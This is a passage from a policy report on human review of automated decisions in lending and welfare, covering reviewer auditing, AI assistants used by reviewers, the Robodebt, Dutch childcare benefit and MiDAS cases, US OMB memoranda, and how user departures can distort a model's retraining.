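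The chance to take part may matter more than the presence of a human. Yurrita and colleagues (2023) varied explanations, human oversight and the ability to contest a decision in a loan scenario with 267 participants. Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. They found no evidence that human oversight improved either judgement. This seems to conflict with the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which participants preferred human deciders. One possible reason is that oversight does little for an applicant if the overseer never hears from her, whereas an appeal guarantees her a hearing.

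*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) examined contestability, the ability to challenge a decision, in 65 submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics. The submitters disagreed about what contestability is, but tended to treat it as a way to protect individuals, with much the same procedures as for human decisions. In practice, people often struggle to use such procedures. The paper cites a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against content moderation. Many of the 230 had trouble with the process, and often they could find no instructions for appealing or received no answer.

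For a lender, this suggests a short phone call before the decision and a letter that responds to what the applicant said. If she said a default belonged to somebody else, the letter should state which records the reviewer compared and what they showed. A call takes time, and people also want speed, so the lender could make the call optional. The lender should not rely on satisfaction surveys to judge the reviews, because applicants can feel well treated by a reviewer who misses most of the machine's mistakes.

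### Staffing 600 reviews

Suppose a fifth of the hypothetical lender's 3,000 rejected applicants ask for review. If creditworthy people are no more likely to ask than others, the 600 cases include 120 wrongful rejections and 480 sound ones. At 45 minutes each, which allows time to read the documents, phone the applicant and write reasons, the reviews take 450 hours a month, the work of just over three full-time employees. At €30 an hour, the reviews cost €13,500 a month, or about €2 for each of the 7,000 loans the system approves.

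What the lender gets for this money depends on how well the reviewers tell the 120 from the 480.

| How the reviewers decide | Wrongful rejections corrected | New errors | Errors left among the 600 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Overturn half the wrongful rejections and a tenth of the sound ones | 60 | 48 | 108 |
| Overturn 5% regardless of merit | 6 | 24 | 138 |
| Overturn only when documents prove a mistake | 40 | 5 | 85 |

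Because there are four sound rejections for every wrongful one, the reviewers in the second row reduce total errors by only 12, and each correction they make costs €225 in staff time. Reviewers who overturn 5% of rejections regardless of merit correct 6 errors at €2,250 each and leave the lender with more errors than before. The figures in the last row are invented, but they illustrate why it can help to concentrate on facts. Reviewers who demand proof miss 80 of the 120 wrongful rejections but add very few new errors.

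The lender also has a financial reason to prefer the cautious approach. If it earns €400 on each good loan and loses €2,000 on each bad one, the reviewers in the second row cost it €72,000 a month before wages, while those who require proof earn it €6,000. But a review that only checks documents does almost nothing for an applicant whose file is accurate but whom the model has misjudged. A regulator that wants to protect her has to accept that lenders will make more bad loans, and should expect them to resist.

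Shortening the reviews can save time but add more errors than it corrects. At 15 minutes each, the lender would save 300 hours. But if the reviewers then caught only 30% of the wrongful rejections and still overturned a tenth of the sound ones, they would correct 36 errors and add 48. The lender would do better to divide the full 450 hours unevenly, for instance 30 minutes on each of 400 routine cases and 75 minutes on each of the 200 where the applicant has sent new evidence.

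The lender also needs spare capacity. If it has staff for 600 reviews a month and receives 700 requests a month, the backlog after six months is 600 cases. A new appeal would then wait a month before anyone opened it, which uses up the usual one-month deadline for a reply. Demand will also jump whenever a fault in the system causes many refusals, which is when applicants most need a careful reading. Trained staff from other departments could help then, if they already have authority to overturn decisions.

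### When the reviewer uses an AI assistant

A loan officer reviewing an appeal may well use a language model to summarise the file, compare documents and draft her reasons. A right to a human decision seldom specifies whether she may. A complete ban would make reviews slower and more expensive, and she would lose a tool that might detect an error, such as a wrong date of birth, before she did. But if the model also recommends an outcome and she adopts it, the applicant has in effect received a second automated decision.

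Where staff rely heavily on recommendations from any decision-support system, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the system is operating on its own and design their oversight accordingly. A drafter could apply the same presumption to AI assistants that reviewers use, so that the organisation has to show what the reviewer added.

Some of the assistant's tasks affect the loan officer's judgement more than others. Searching a file, translating a letter or checking arithmetic leaves the judgement to her. Summarising is riskier than it looks, because a summary that leaves out the hospital stay can determine the outcome before she starts. She should read the applicant's own statement in full, and the assistant should link each point in its summary to the document behind it. The assistant should give a recommendation only after she has recorded a provisional view.

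Independence matters for the software an officer uses as well as for the officer. Suppose the officer working alone misses 60 of the 120 wrongful rejections. An assistant whose mistakes were unrelated to the original model's might point out half of those, so she would catch 90 in total. An assistant that used the same model and the same credit file would probably catch few of them, and she might leave some rejections in place that she would otherwise have corrected, because the assistant also favored refusal. The lender should therefore disclose whether the two systems share a model, a vendor or a data source.

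Asking the officer for a provisional view before she sees the machine's output is a form of cognitive forcing, a task design that makes people think before they accept advice. The Dutch Data Protection Authority recommends it for testing whether staff exercise their own judgement. It also warns about anchoring, in which the first information people see pulls their later judgements towards it. In an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. Reviewers may therefore complain to managers about the procedure even when it works.

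Seeing a score can also change how much weight people give to risk. Green and Chen (2021) had 2,140 people make simulated decisions about bail and government loans. In the loan setting, seeing a risk assessment made participants more averse to risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. A reviewer who reads the applicant's documents before seeing the score is more likely to consider the applicant's need for the loan as well as the risk of default.

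There is evidence that it makes little difference whether people see an AI's opinion before or after forming their own. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) randomised 70 clinicians to diagnose cases with ordinary resources or with a language model that gave its opinion either before or after theirs. Average accuracy was 75% with ordinary resources, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant. But the AI was usually right on these cases, scoring 90% on its own. Appealed decisions include a higher proportion of AI mistakes, so protection against anchoring is likely to matter more there.

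A completely blind review would also stop the reviewer from finding out why the machine went wrong. If she never learns that it relied on a default, she may not think to question it. The sensible compromise is for her to read the documents and record a view, then see the machine's reasons, and then decide. If she changes her mind, she should note which fact persuaded her. Even this review is only partly blind, because she knows that everyone who appeals has already been refused.

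### Auditing the reviewers

The rate at which reviewers overturn the system's decisions is the easiest figure to collect, but it can mislead. The reviewers who corrected 60 errors and added 48 overturned 108 of 600 decisions, or 18%. Overturning 108 decisions at random would give the same rate but correct only about 22 errors and add about 86. The Dutch authority treats the rate as a starting point for further investigation, which seems right.

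An auditor needs to know which refusals were wrong. Repayment records cannot show this for refusals that the reviewer upheld, so the lender can ask a panel of experienced loan officers to decide a sample again without seeing the machine's output or the first reviewer's answer. The lender should mix in an equal number of applications that the machine approved and remove the appeal letters, so that the panel doesn't assume every file is a refusal. The panel will also make mistakes, so the auditor should treat its answers as a good estimate of merit rather than as the truth.

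| Measure | How to use it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Overturn rate by merit | Compare the rates for refusals the panel considers wrong and those it considers sound | The rates are nearly the same |
| Time per case | Compare active reading time with the length of the file | Long files take no longer than short ones |
| Agreement with blind review | Subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce | Little agreement remains |
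| Planted errors | Add invented files with known mistakes | Reviewers miss more of them late in a shift |
| Use of new evidence | Check whether the written reasons discuss what the applicant sent | Stock reasons appear whatever she sent |
| Repayment after review | Compare loans granted on review with other loans of similar size | Far more of the reviewed loans default |

Agreement needs the correction for chance because most appeals fail. If the panel would overturn 18% of refusals and a reviewer overturns 5% at random, the two will still agree on about 79% of cases. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the reviewer and the panel agree on 85% of cases, kappa is (0.85 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79), or roughly 0.3, which indicates much weaker agreement than the 85% suggests.

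The EDPS and the Dutch authority recommend testing reviewers with planted errors, a method the Dutch authority calls mystery shopping. This is the most direct test of whether reviewers notice mistakes, because the auditor knows the right answer in advance. The planted files should resemble real ones, including ordinary errors such as mistaking one person for another, and must never delay or alter a real person's case.

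The EDPS gives sampling 10% of decision logs as an example. For the lender, that means 60 appeals a month, perhaps 12 of them wrongful rejections. With so few, an estimate of the share that reviewers catch could be off by nearly 30 percentage points in either direction. Over a year, the sample would contain about 144 wrongful rejections, and the margin would shrink to about 8 points. Figures for each of the three reviewers would be less precise, so a manager should not rank the reviewers on a single month's results.

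If the panel keeps finding the same mistake, the lender should repair the system and reopen similar refusals, including those of people who never appealed. The EDPS checklist says that a system needing frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes should not be in production until the organisation has dealt with the risks. Reviewers can spot such patterns early, but only if they feel safe reporting them. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can discourage staff from questioning an algorithm, as it did in Poland. The lender can reduce that risk by auditing upheld refusals as closely as reversals and reserving discipline for clear neglect, such as deciding a case without opening the applicant's documents.

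## Protecting people who cannot leave

A welfare claimant has no other agency to turn to, so making it easier to switch would not help her. Well-trained reviewers can help only if her case reaches them. Public agencies therefore need safeguards that also protect people who never complain.

### Giving up a benefit

In *Administrative Burden* (2018), Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan describe the difficulties of dealing with the state. People have to find out that a benefit exists, complete forms and gather documents, and often put up with stress or stigma. Many never complete the process. In Britain, official estimates suggest that roughly a third of pensioner households entitled to Pension Credit, a top-up for people on low incomes, do not claim it.

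Some people who do not claim a benefit may not want it. Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo tested this in a 2019 study of about 30,000 elderly people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but did not receive it. Over nine months, 6% of those who were not contacted enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got a letter and 18% of those who also got help with the application. So the process had kept a good number from enrolling, although most did not enrol even with help.

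Economists have sometimes defended such obstacles by arguing that they deter the people who need the money least. Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer's *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023) finds mixed evidence for this in Indiana, which moved claims in about two-thirds of its counties from local caseworkers to a remote, partly automated service run by IBM. Within a year, enrolment fell by 15% in food assistance, 24% in cash assistance and 4% in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The people deterred from applying were less needy, as the theory predicts, but those who dropped out after joining were needier. An agency that sees the number of existing claimants fall therefore has reason to check for errors before it counts the savings.

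### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to find and recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) explains that the system spread this income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

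Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other half. She correctly reports no income while on the benefit. Averaging spreads her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$500 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$175 each fortnight, or A$2,275 in all, even though she owes nothing.

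Officials had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, from the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, reproduces parts of a public inquiry's findings on what changed. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files for each year, contacting claimants and using legal powers to get information from employers. Robodebt began with 866,857 possible overpayments over three years and left claimants to disprove them, sometimes five years after the event. If someone did not reply or could not explain the difference, the system raised a debt and could add a 10% penalty. People still on benefits had 28 days to arrange repayment before the department started deducting money from their payments.

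Under the robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected around A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It later returned the money and cancelled the debts. A settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million. On 23 June 2026 the court approved another, worth up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. The New Daily (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants. Those who qualify can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. Some relatives can also claim if the debts contributed to a person's death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, individually assessed payments are expected to begin in mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme started.

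An opt-out would have helped few of these people. Many had stopped claiming years earlier, and anyone who missed the department's letter would also have missed the offer of a human review. A compulsory human check before each debt was issued would have helped much more, because an officer who asked the student's employer for payslips would have seen when she was working. But the officer would have needed permission to look at such evidence, and in January 2017 a whistleblower said staff could not check the system's results against evidence people had already provided.

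Human review after a decision often worked, but only for the person who asked for it. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counted 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal questioned income averaging, and about 114 in which it accepted the method. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the department never challenged the adverse ones at the second tier, so it could lose a case and keep averaging everyone else's income. In May 2018 an internal recommendation warned that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a 2021 judgment that held the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing to a court.

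Suspending the scheme, ideally before the national launch, would have prevented most of the harm. The pilot had implied that 60% of the planned interventions would produce probably inaccurate debts. The department paused the scheme in January 2017, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), but restarted it after the Ombudsman concluded in April that it complied with the law. The commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. Averaging continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised the government in September 2019 that parts of the process were unlawful. A rule on suspension therefore also has to specify who can approve a restart, and that approval should not depend on the agency's own account of the law.

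### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance and had to account for it later. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and for some of that time the model counted not being Dutch as a sign of risk. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials received no explanation for a family's high score.

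The authority's practices beyond the model were also part of the problem. It investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to their customers as a group. In 2014 it stopped payments to about 300 families who used one agency before establishing whether each had done anything wrong. Under its reading of the law, a parent who could not prove she had paid a small part of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit. She might then owe tens of thousands of euros because of a missing receipt or a few hundred euros left unpaid. The authority also refused manageable repayment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence.

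A parliamentary committee published its findings in December 2020 as *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). It held parliament, the government and the courts partly responsible. The cabinet resigned the following month, and the state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim.

Letting families opt out of the algorithm would have changed little in this case, because the model already passed cases to a human. Human review was not enough either, because officials who knew only that a family had a high score had some reason to expect wrongdoing, and those who found a trivial mistake still applied the all-or-nothing rule. The country's highest administrative court upheld that rule until October 2019, so most parents who appealed on this point lost. A safeguard triggered only when successful appeals reached a threshold would therefore have missed the problem for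 years.

The authority needed to suspend the debts, because switching off the model would not have stopped the recoveries either. It had good reason to do so by 2017. That March, one of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised that it had acted wrongly towards the 300 families and should compensate them. In August, the National Ombudsman publicly recommended compensation too.

### Michigan's MiDAS

The US state of Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to administer unemployment benefits. The software compared claimants' records with employers' records and treated differences as possible fraud. It sent suspects a questionnaire, often through an online account that they had stopped using when they found work, and gave them ten days to answer. If they didn't, it could find them guilty of fraud without human involvement. The state then demanded repayment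 with a penalty of up to four times that amount, plus interest, and took money from their wages and tax refunds.

The state ended fully automated fraud findings in 2015, after claimants filed a federal lawsuit, and later reviewed its old cases. Robert Charette reported the results in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018.

| How the agency decided | Cases reviewed | Wrong fraud findings | Approximate number |
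|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Human involvement may have improved the decisions by less than the table suggests, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Nearly 10,000 people received a wrong fraud finding even though a human had played some part in it. Automation bias may explain some of these findings. But when the claimant never saw the questions, a reviewer who reads only the file also has nothing to check the software's result against.

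An opt-out offered through those unused accounts would have failed for the same reason. Suspension could have worked within months if the state had telephoned a random sample of the people it accused. Compensation took far longer than the scheme had lasted. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court confirmed that claimants could seek damages under the state constitution, and the state agreed to a US$20 million settlement later that year.

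### Cases since 2025

Simple data matching still causes similar failures. In 2025 the UK tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested that they had left the country for good. The records missed many return journeys, and some families had never made the outward trip. After complaints that autumn, HMRC decided to check employment records and write to people before stopping their payments. Checking first is the right order, and HMRC could have done it from the start by sending a letter and waiting a month.

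In August 2025, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on a different automated system, which enforces jobseekers' obligations. A 2022 change in the law required the government to consider people's circumstances before cancelling their payments, but the software was not updated. Between April 2022 and July 2024, the government cancelled payments to 964 people without doing so. None of them could have found the mistake by checking their own records, because the error was in the software.

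### Substitutes for exit

The most valuable substitute for a right to exit is to keep paying benefits until a human has decided the case. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cut off welfare, because a claimant may have nothing to live on while waiting for a later hearing. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it declined to extend this requirement to disability benefits, partly because they do not depend on financial need. That distinction is hard to defend for a disabled person with no savings.

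For debts, the equivalent is to let the claimant keep the money during a dispute. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency not start or continue recovering a debt while someone is contesting it, unless a law expressly allows it. Continuing payments during a dispute doesn't help first-time applicants, who have no payment to continue and may need an interim one. A claimant who loses can also end up owing more, which may frighten people with good cases into giving up. The agency should therefore not reclaim payments made during an honest dispute.

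Putting the burden of proof on the agency protects people who do not respond. Under Robodebt and MiDAS, agencies could treat silence as evidence of a debt or fraud. An agency can reasonably require a claimant to answer questions and hand over documents she still has, because she may be the only one who knows about cash work or a partner who has moved in. But if she does not answer, the agency should use its own powers to get payslips or bank records. A legislature that adopts this rule has to accept that the agency will fail to recover some real overpayments, particularly old ones.

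Claimants also need someone who can challenge the method for all of them at once. When Madeleine Masterton, an Australian nurse, challenged her Robodebt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government dropped the debt and the case ended without a ruling on income averaging. A charity or legal centre with standing to complain for a group could continue after the agency had settled with one member. Article 80 of the GDPR gives non-profit bodies a similar role in data protection, though member states decide whether they can act without a mandate from the people affected. Group claims are slow, and they depend on what the agency discloses. The first Robodebt settlement came before the royal commission published thousands of documents, including many that the claimants' lawyers had never seen.

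Halting a system once the share of successful appeals passes a set limit could stop it much sooner. The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017) reports that in the year to March 2017, the tribunal set aside decisions in 960 of 2,699 appeals (36%) about Australian benefit debts. Those figures cover every kind of debt, but if Robodebt appeals succeeded at least as often, a limit of 25% would have stopped the scheme more than two and a half years before it ended.

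The rate of lost appeals is an unreliable trigger on its own. A sound system can exceed the limit if mainly people with strong cases appeal, while the victims of a bad one may not know that they can. An agency can also keep the rate down by conceding cases before the tribunal rules, so concessions should count as losses. A safer rule would use a high rate of lost appeals to trigger an independent check of, say, 200 randomly chosen decisions, and would halt the system if 12 or more were wrong. A system with a 2% error rate would produce about four errors and reach 12 less than once in a thousand checks, while one with a 20% error rate would produce about 40. The check has to test the decisions against the law as well as the facts, because a check of the facts alone would have passed the Dutch recoveries.

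Australia has adopted a weaker version of this. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. The tribunal can compel an agency to take part in a hearing, and its president must tell ministers about systemic problems. Kyrou thinks these powers would have led the tribunal to confront Robodebt by March 2017. That seems plausible, because secrecy let the department ignore its defeats. But the reforms do not automatically stop a system while the tribunal considers it. The Administrative Review Council, which Australia revived after Robodebt, decided in May 2025 to examine the rules on social security reviews.

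People need to be able to deal with an agency without using a website. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the Australian benefits agency let people reach it online, by telephone or in person, with particular attention to those who lack technology or digital skills or live in remote areas. Arkansas did the opposite in 2018, when it required some Medicaid recipients to report their working hours and at first accepted reports only online. About 18,000 people lost their insurance, although a study by Benjamin Sommers and colleagues found that more than 95% of the group subject to the rule already met it or qualified for an exemption. Staff in offices and on phone lines also need the power to correct the record and stop a deduction, because without it they can do little more than help the claimant use the website.

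### US federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. OMB's memorandum *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required agencies, where practicable, to let people opt out of AI that affected their rights and deal with a human instead. The opt-out had to be prominent and accessible. In April 2025, under a new president, OMB replaced the memorandum with one that contains no general opt-out.

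| | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Opting out | Required where practicable | Only in pilot programmes, when possible |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Required | No general requirement |
| Human review | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
| AI that breaks the rules | Agency must stop using it | Agency must stop using it |

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, interpret the removal of notice and opt-out provisions as a shift from individual rights towards risk management. They also find much continuity, including testing before use, monitoring and appeals. Friedler worked on the 2024 version and may therefore welcome the continuity more, but the two texts support this finding.

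Benefit claimants lost less than the table suggests. The 2024 opt-out did not apply to AI used solely against fraud, the kind many wrongly accused claimants would have wanted to escape. An agency could also waive the opt-out by showing that a human alternative would be less fair or would cause undue hardship. The loss of notice is probably more serious, because a person who doesn't know that software contributed to a decision is less likely to know what to challenge. But under the 2025 memorandum, AI is presumed to be high-impact if it is a principal basis for decisions about benefit eligibility, fraud or penalties, and agencies have duties to test and monitor high-impact AI and to offer review.

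Neither memorandum would have covered the Michigan scheme, because both bind federal agencies and the state ran MiDAS. They probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt's arithmetic either, even if a federal agency had used it, because the 2025 definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by humans. Friedler and Selbst report that the definition did not change between the two memoranda. A drafter should therefore define the safeguard by the decision's effect on a person, not by the technology used to make it.

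Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they met the 2025 requirements. They can waive individual requirements, but must normally publish a summary of each waiver and its justification. A claimant's lawyer should look for these summaries. The lawyer should also check for a newer memorandum, because OMB can replace its rules without a vote in Congress, and the 2024 version lasted only about a year.

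### Delay and public money

These protections cost money and slow the agency down, which is a valid but limited objection to them. During every week spent checking a suspected overpayment, the agency keeps paying someone who may not qualify, at the expense of taxpayers and other claimants. Suppose software flags 1,000 claimants a month, of whom 600 are ineligible, and each receives €250 a week. If a caseworker takes two weeks to decide each case, the agency pays €300,000 to ineligible people in the meantime. At 45 minutes a case and €30 an hour, the checks add €22,500 in wages.

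In return, 400 eligible families avoid a two-week wait for €200,000 in payments, which could have left them unable to pay their rent. The rule also gives the agency a reason to hurry. If extra staff cut the wait to one week, the agency would save €150,000 a month, several times the original wage bill. When the payment stops first, the agency has no such incentive because the claimant bears the cost of delay. New awards need not slow down, because software can still approve straightforward claims immediately.

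The case for waiting weakens as the software improves. If 950 of the 1,000 were ineligible, the agency would pay them €475,000 during the two weeks to protect 50 families. A legislature might then reasonably set a shorter limit or require quicker replies from claimants. But it should want evidence from a random sample that the software is that accurate, since the agencies behind Robodebt and MiDAS also believed they were finding real debts.

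Supporters of safeguards often point out that Robodebt lost money. The government expected its package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The New Daily puts the cost at more than A$2.4 billion, which is close to the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements. The government was never entitled to the debts, so the settlements, worth up to A$660 million, are a fairer measure of what it paid for skipping the checks, not counting the cost of running and dismantling the scheme. Under the old method, officers examined the 20,000 or so most suspicious files a year, and they had probably already found most of the money that people really owed.

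## Reading departures as evidence about the system

A welfare agency saves money when claimants give up, whereas a shop that drives its customers away normally loses money and looks for the reason. If organizations that use AI systems also lost money when people left, departures could help with alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Developers and regulators would see people leaving a harmful system and know that it needed repair.

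Departures have some advantages as evidence. Organisations usually record them already, and people can leave without understanding the system or writing a complaint. People also tend to give something up when they leave, so a departure is harder to fake than a five-star rating.

### Conditions for a useful signal

Departures work as a correction signal only if people notice the harm, can leave, and leave because of the harm, and only if the operator loses something when they go. Each condition often fails. Someone refused a loan because a stranger defaulted may assume the refusal was fair. A job seeker may apply through a system she considers illegitimate because she needs the work. People also leave for reasons unrelated to harm, as when users of a recruitment site find jobs. And the operator may lose nothing. A lender may not mind losing an applicant it has already refused, and the platforms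 that Frey and Schneider describe can profit when a user leaves a community.

These failures compound. Suppose a platform treats 1,000 people wrongly. Half of them notice, 40% of those who notice could leave, and half of those who could leave do so because of the mistake. That makes 100 departures. If another 400 people leave because they moved house or lost interest, the operator sees 500. Halving the number of mistakes would lower the total only to 450, which a manager could easily mistake for seasonal variation.

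Comparing two systems by their departures can be misleading, even when everyone a system harms leaves if they can and nobody else leaves.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Users harmed | 40% | 10% |
| Harmed users who can leave | 5% | 60% |
| Users who leave | 2% | 6% |

System A harms four times as many people as System B, but a third as many leave it. A regulator who ranked the systems by departures would investigate System B, the less harmful one. Dividing each system's departure rate by the share of people who can leave it gives the true harm rates, 40% for A and 10% for B, but operators rarely know that share.

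Changes in the departure rate within one system are more informative. If a speech recognition service updates its model and departures among non-native speakers rise from 1% to 4% a week while other users stay, the update is the likely cause, since those speakers' alternatives probably did not improve in the same week.

### How departures change the average

Departures also change who remains, which distorts other measures of quality. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, set out a simple model of this process. Each group's size in the next period equals its current size times its retention, plus new arrivals:

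λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here λₖ(t) is the expected number of users from group k in period t, and bₖ is the number who arrive each period. Rₖ is the group's average loss, meaning how badly the model serves it. The function ν turns that loss into the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises.

A group stops growing when arrivals equal departures, which happens at a size of bₖ / (1 − ν), where bₖ is the number of users who arrive each period and ν is the fraction who stay. Suppose two groups each gain 100 users per period, and users leave in proportion to the errors they suffer.

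| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Error rate | 10% | 40% |
| Retention | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Settled size | 1,000 | 250 |
| Departures per period, once settled | 100 | 100 |

The average error rate among current users is then 16%, because four-fifths of them belong to the well-served group. Among arrivals it is 25%. If the service started with 100 users in each group, its average error rate would have started at 25%, fallen to about 18% after ten periods and ended at 16%. A manager watching that figure would see steady progress, although nobody had improved the model.

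Counting departures by group would not reveal the problem either, because at the settled sizes 100 people leave each group every period, whatever the error rates. The manager has to divide by group size to see that Group 2 loses 40% of its members each period and Group 1 only 10%.

The model assumes that each person decides independently and responds only to how well the system serves their group. In practice, people also consider their alternatives. If Group 2 had nowhere else to go, its retention might also be 0.9 despite the 40% error rate. Both groups would then settle at 1,000 and the average error rate among users would be the correct 25%, but both groups would leave at the same rate. An operator therefore needs both figures, because the average among users can understate harm when people leave easily, and departures can understate it when people are locked in. The operator also still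 needs to measure errors among everyone who arrives.

### Retraining on the people who remain

The discussion so far has assumed that the model stays the same. Most developers retrain their models on data from current users, usually to minimise the average loss (empirical risk minimisation). Each person who leaves therefore slightly reduces their group's influence on the next version.

Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate this with a model that outputs a single number for everyone. One group wants −1 and the other wants 1, and each person's loss is the squared distance from what they want. If the groups are the same size, the number with the lowest average loss is 0, and everyone has a loss of 1. If the first group makes up 80% of the data, that number moves to −0.6. The first group's loss falls to 0.16 and the second's rises to 2.56. In their example, the share of people who stay is e^(−loss),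 so 85% of the first group would now stay but only 8% of the second. The next round of training would move the number still closer to −1.

A model that starts out fair may not stay fair. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that equal treatment is unstable if the effect of a small change in the mix of users on the groups' relative losses exceeds a limit, which depends on how readily people leave. In the example, the strength of this effect is 4 and the limit is about 3.4, so any chance imbalance grows until the model serves only one group. The researchers also simulated a classification task in which one rule could serve two equal groups well. In most runs, random fluctuations tipped the model towards one group, and the other group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds of retraining.

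This spiral happens only if serving one group better means serving the other worse. A large modern model can often avoid that trade-off by detecting which dialect someone is using and responding accordingly. The trade-off is more likely in a small scoring model with fixed inputs, or where a company has to decide which group's complaints its engineers will work on. Even a large model will learn less about people who have stopped using it.

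### Training for the worst-served users

Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation as a remedy. The developer minimises the worst average loss that would result if the mix of users changed by a limited amount, rather than the average loss over its current users. The developer must set that limit by guessing the size of the smallest group to protect, say 20% of users, but need not know who belongs to which group. This is useful for a service with no data on its users' ethnicity or first language.

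The method sets a loss threshold η and trains the model to minimise the average of max(loss − η, 0)². With a threshold of 0.3, a user with a loss of 0.1 contributes nothing, one with a loss of 0.4 contributes 0.01, and one with a loss of 0.9 contributes 0.36, or 36 times as much. Training therefore concentrates on the people the model serves worst. The developer tries different thresholds to find the one that gives the tightest guarantee. In the simulated classification task, the method kept accuracy at about 80% for both groups.

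Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on autocomplete systems trained on 366,361 tweets, with different proportions in African-American English and Standard American English. Each of 1,000 online workers used one system to retype ten tweets in one of the two dialects, then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers fed these answers into the retention model. For the African-American English tweets, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with only a slight loss for Standard American English. With a constant 100 arrivals per period, that change in retention would double the size at which the group settles, from about 333 to 667.

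The test was partly artificial. The workers typed tweets the researchers assigned, whatever their own dialect, and saying they would continue is easier than continuing. But the test linked a training method to whether people want to stay, which an accuracy benchmark alone cannot do.

The method is unsuitable for many of the decisions in this report. Hashimoto and colleagues say it should not be used for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not be the groups that have historically suffered discrimination. It also would not help the 600 applicants whom the hypothetical lender wrongly rejected. They never borrow, so the data contain no losses for them that a weighting scheme could give more influence.

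### When people can move between providers

Hashimoto and colleagues studied a single service. When there are several services, people who leave one usually join another, and their data go with them. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) modelled groups that shift towards whichever provider serves them best, while each provider retrains on the users it has. The stable outcome is specialisation, with each group using a single provider. This can be better than the one-provider spiral, because a group that one service neglects may become the main users of another. But that requires enough providers that want the group, and their models must differ.

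Retraining only on current users can also keep people moving between services. *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (2024) considers users who choose the service most likely to give them a favourable decision. When a service retrains on this month's users alone, it loses what it had learned about those who left, which may attract them back and start the cycle again. Giving some weight to data about past users can stabilise this process. A developer could therefore improve the model by keeping data about people who leave, but only within the limits of data protection law, because some people leave precisely to stop the organisation using their data.

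*Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* (2023) addresses the same loss of information by choosing each version of the model partly for its effect on who will still take part later. The method also allows for a small chance that people who left will return. In simulations, it kept groups participating better than methods that account only for the present. In practice, a developer would first have to estimate how people respond to errors, which requires knowing why they left.

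### Acting as a group

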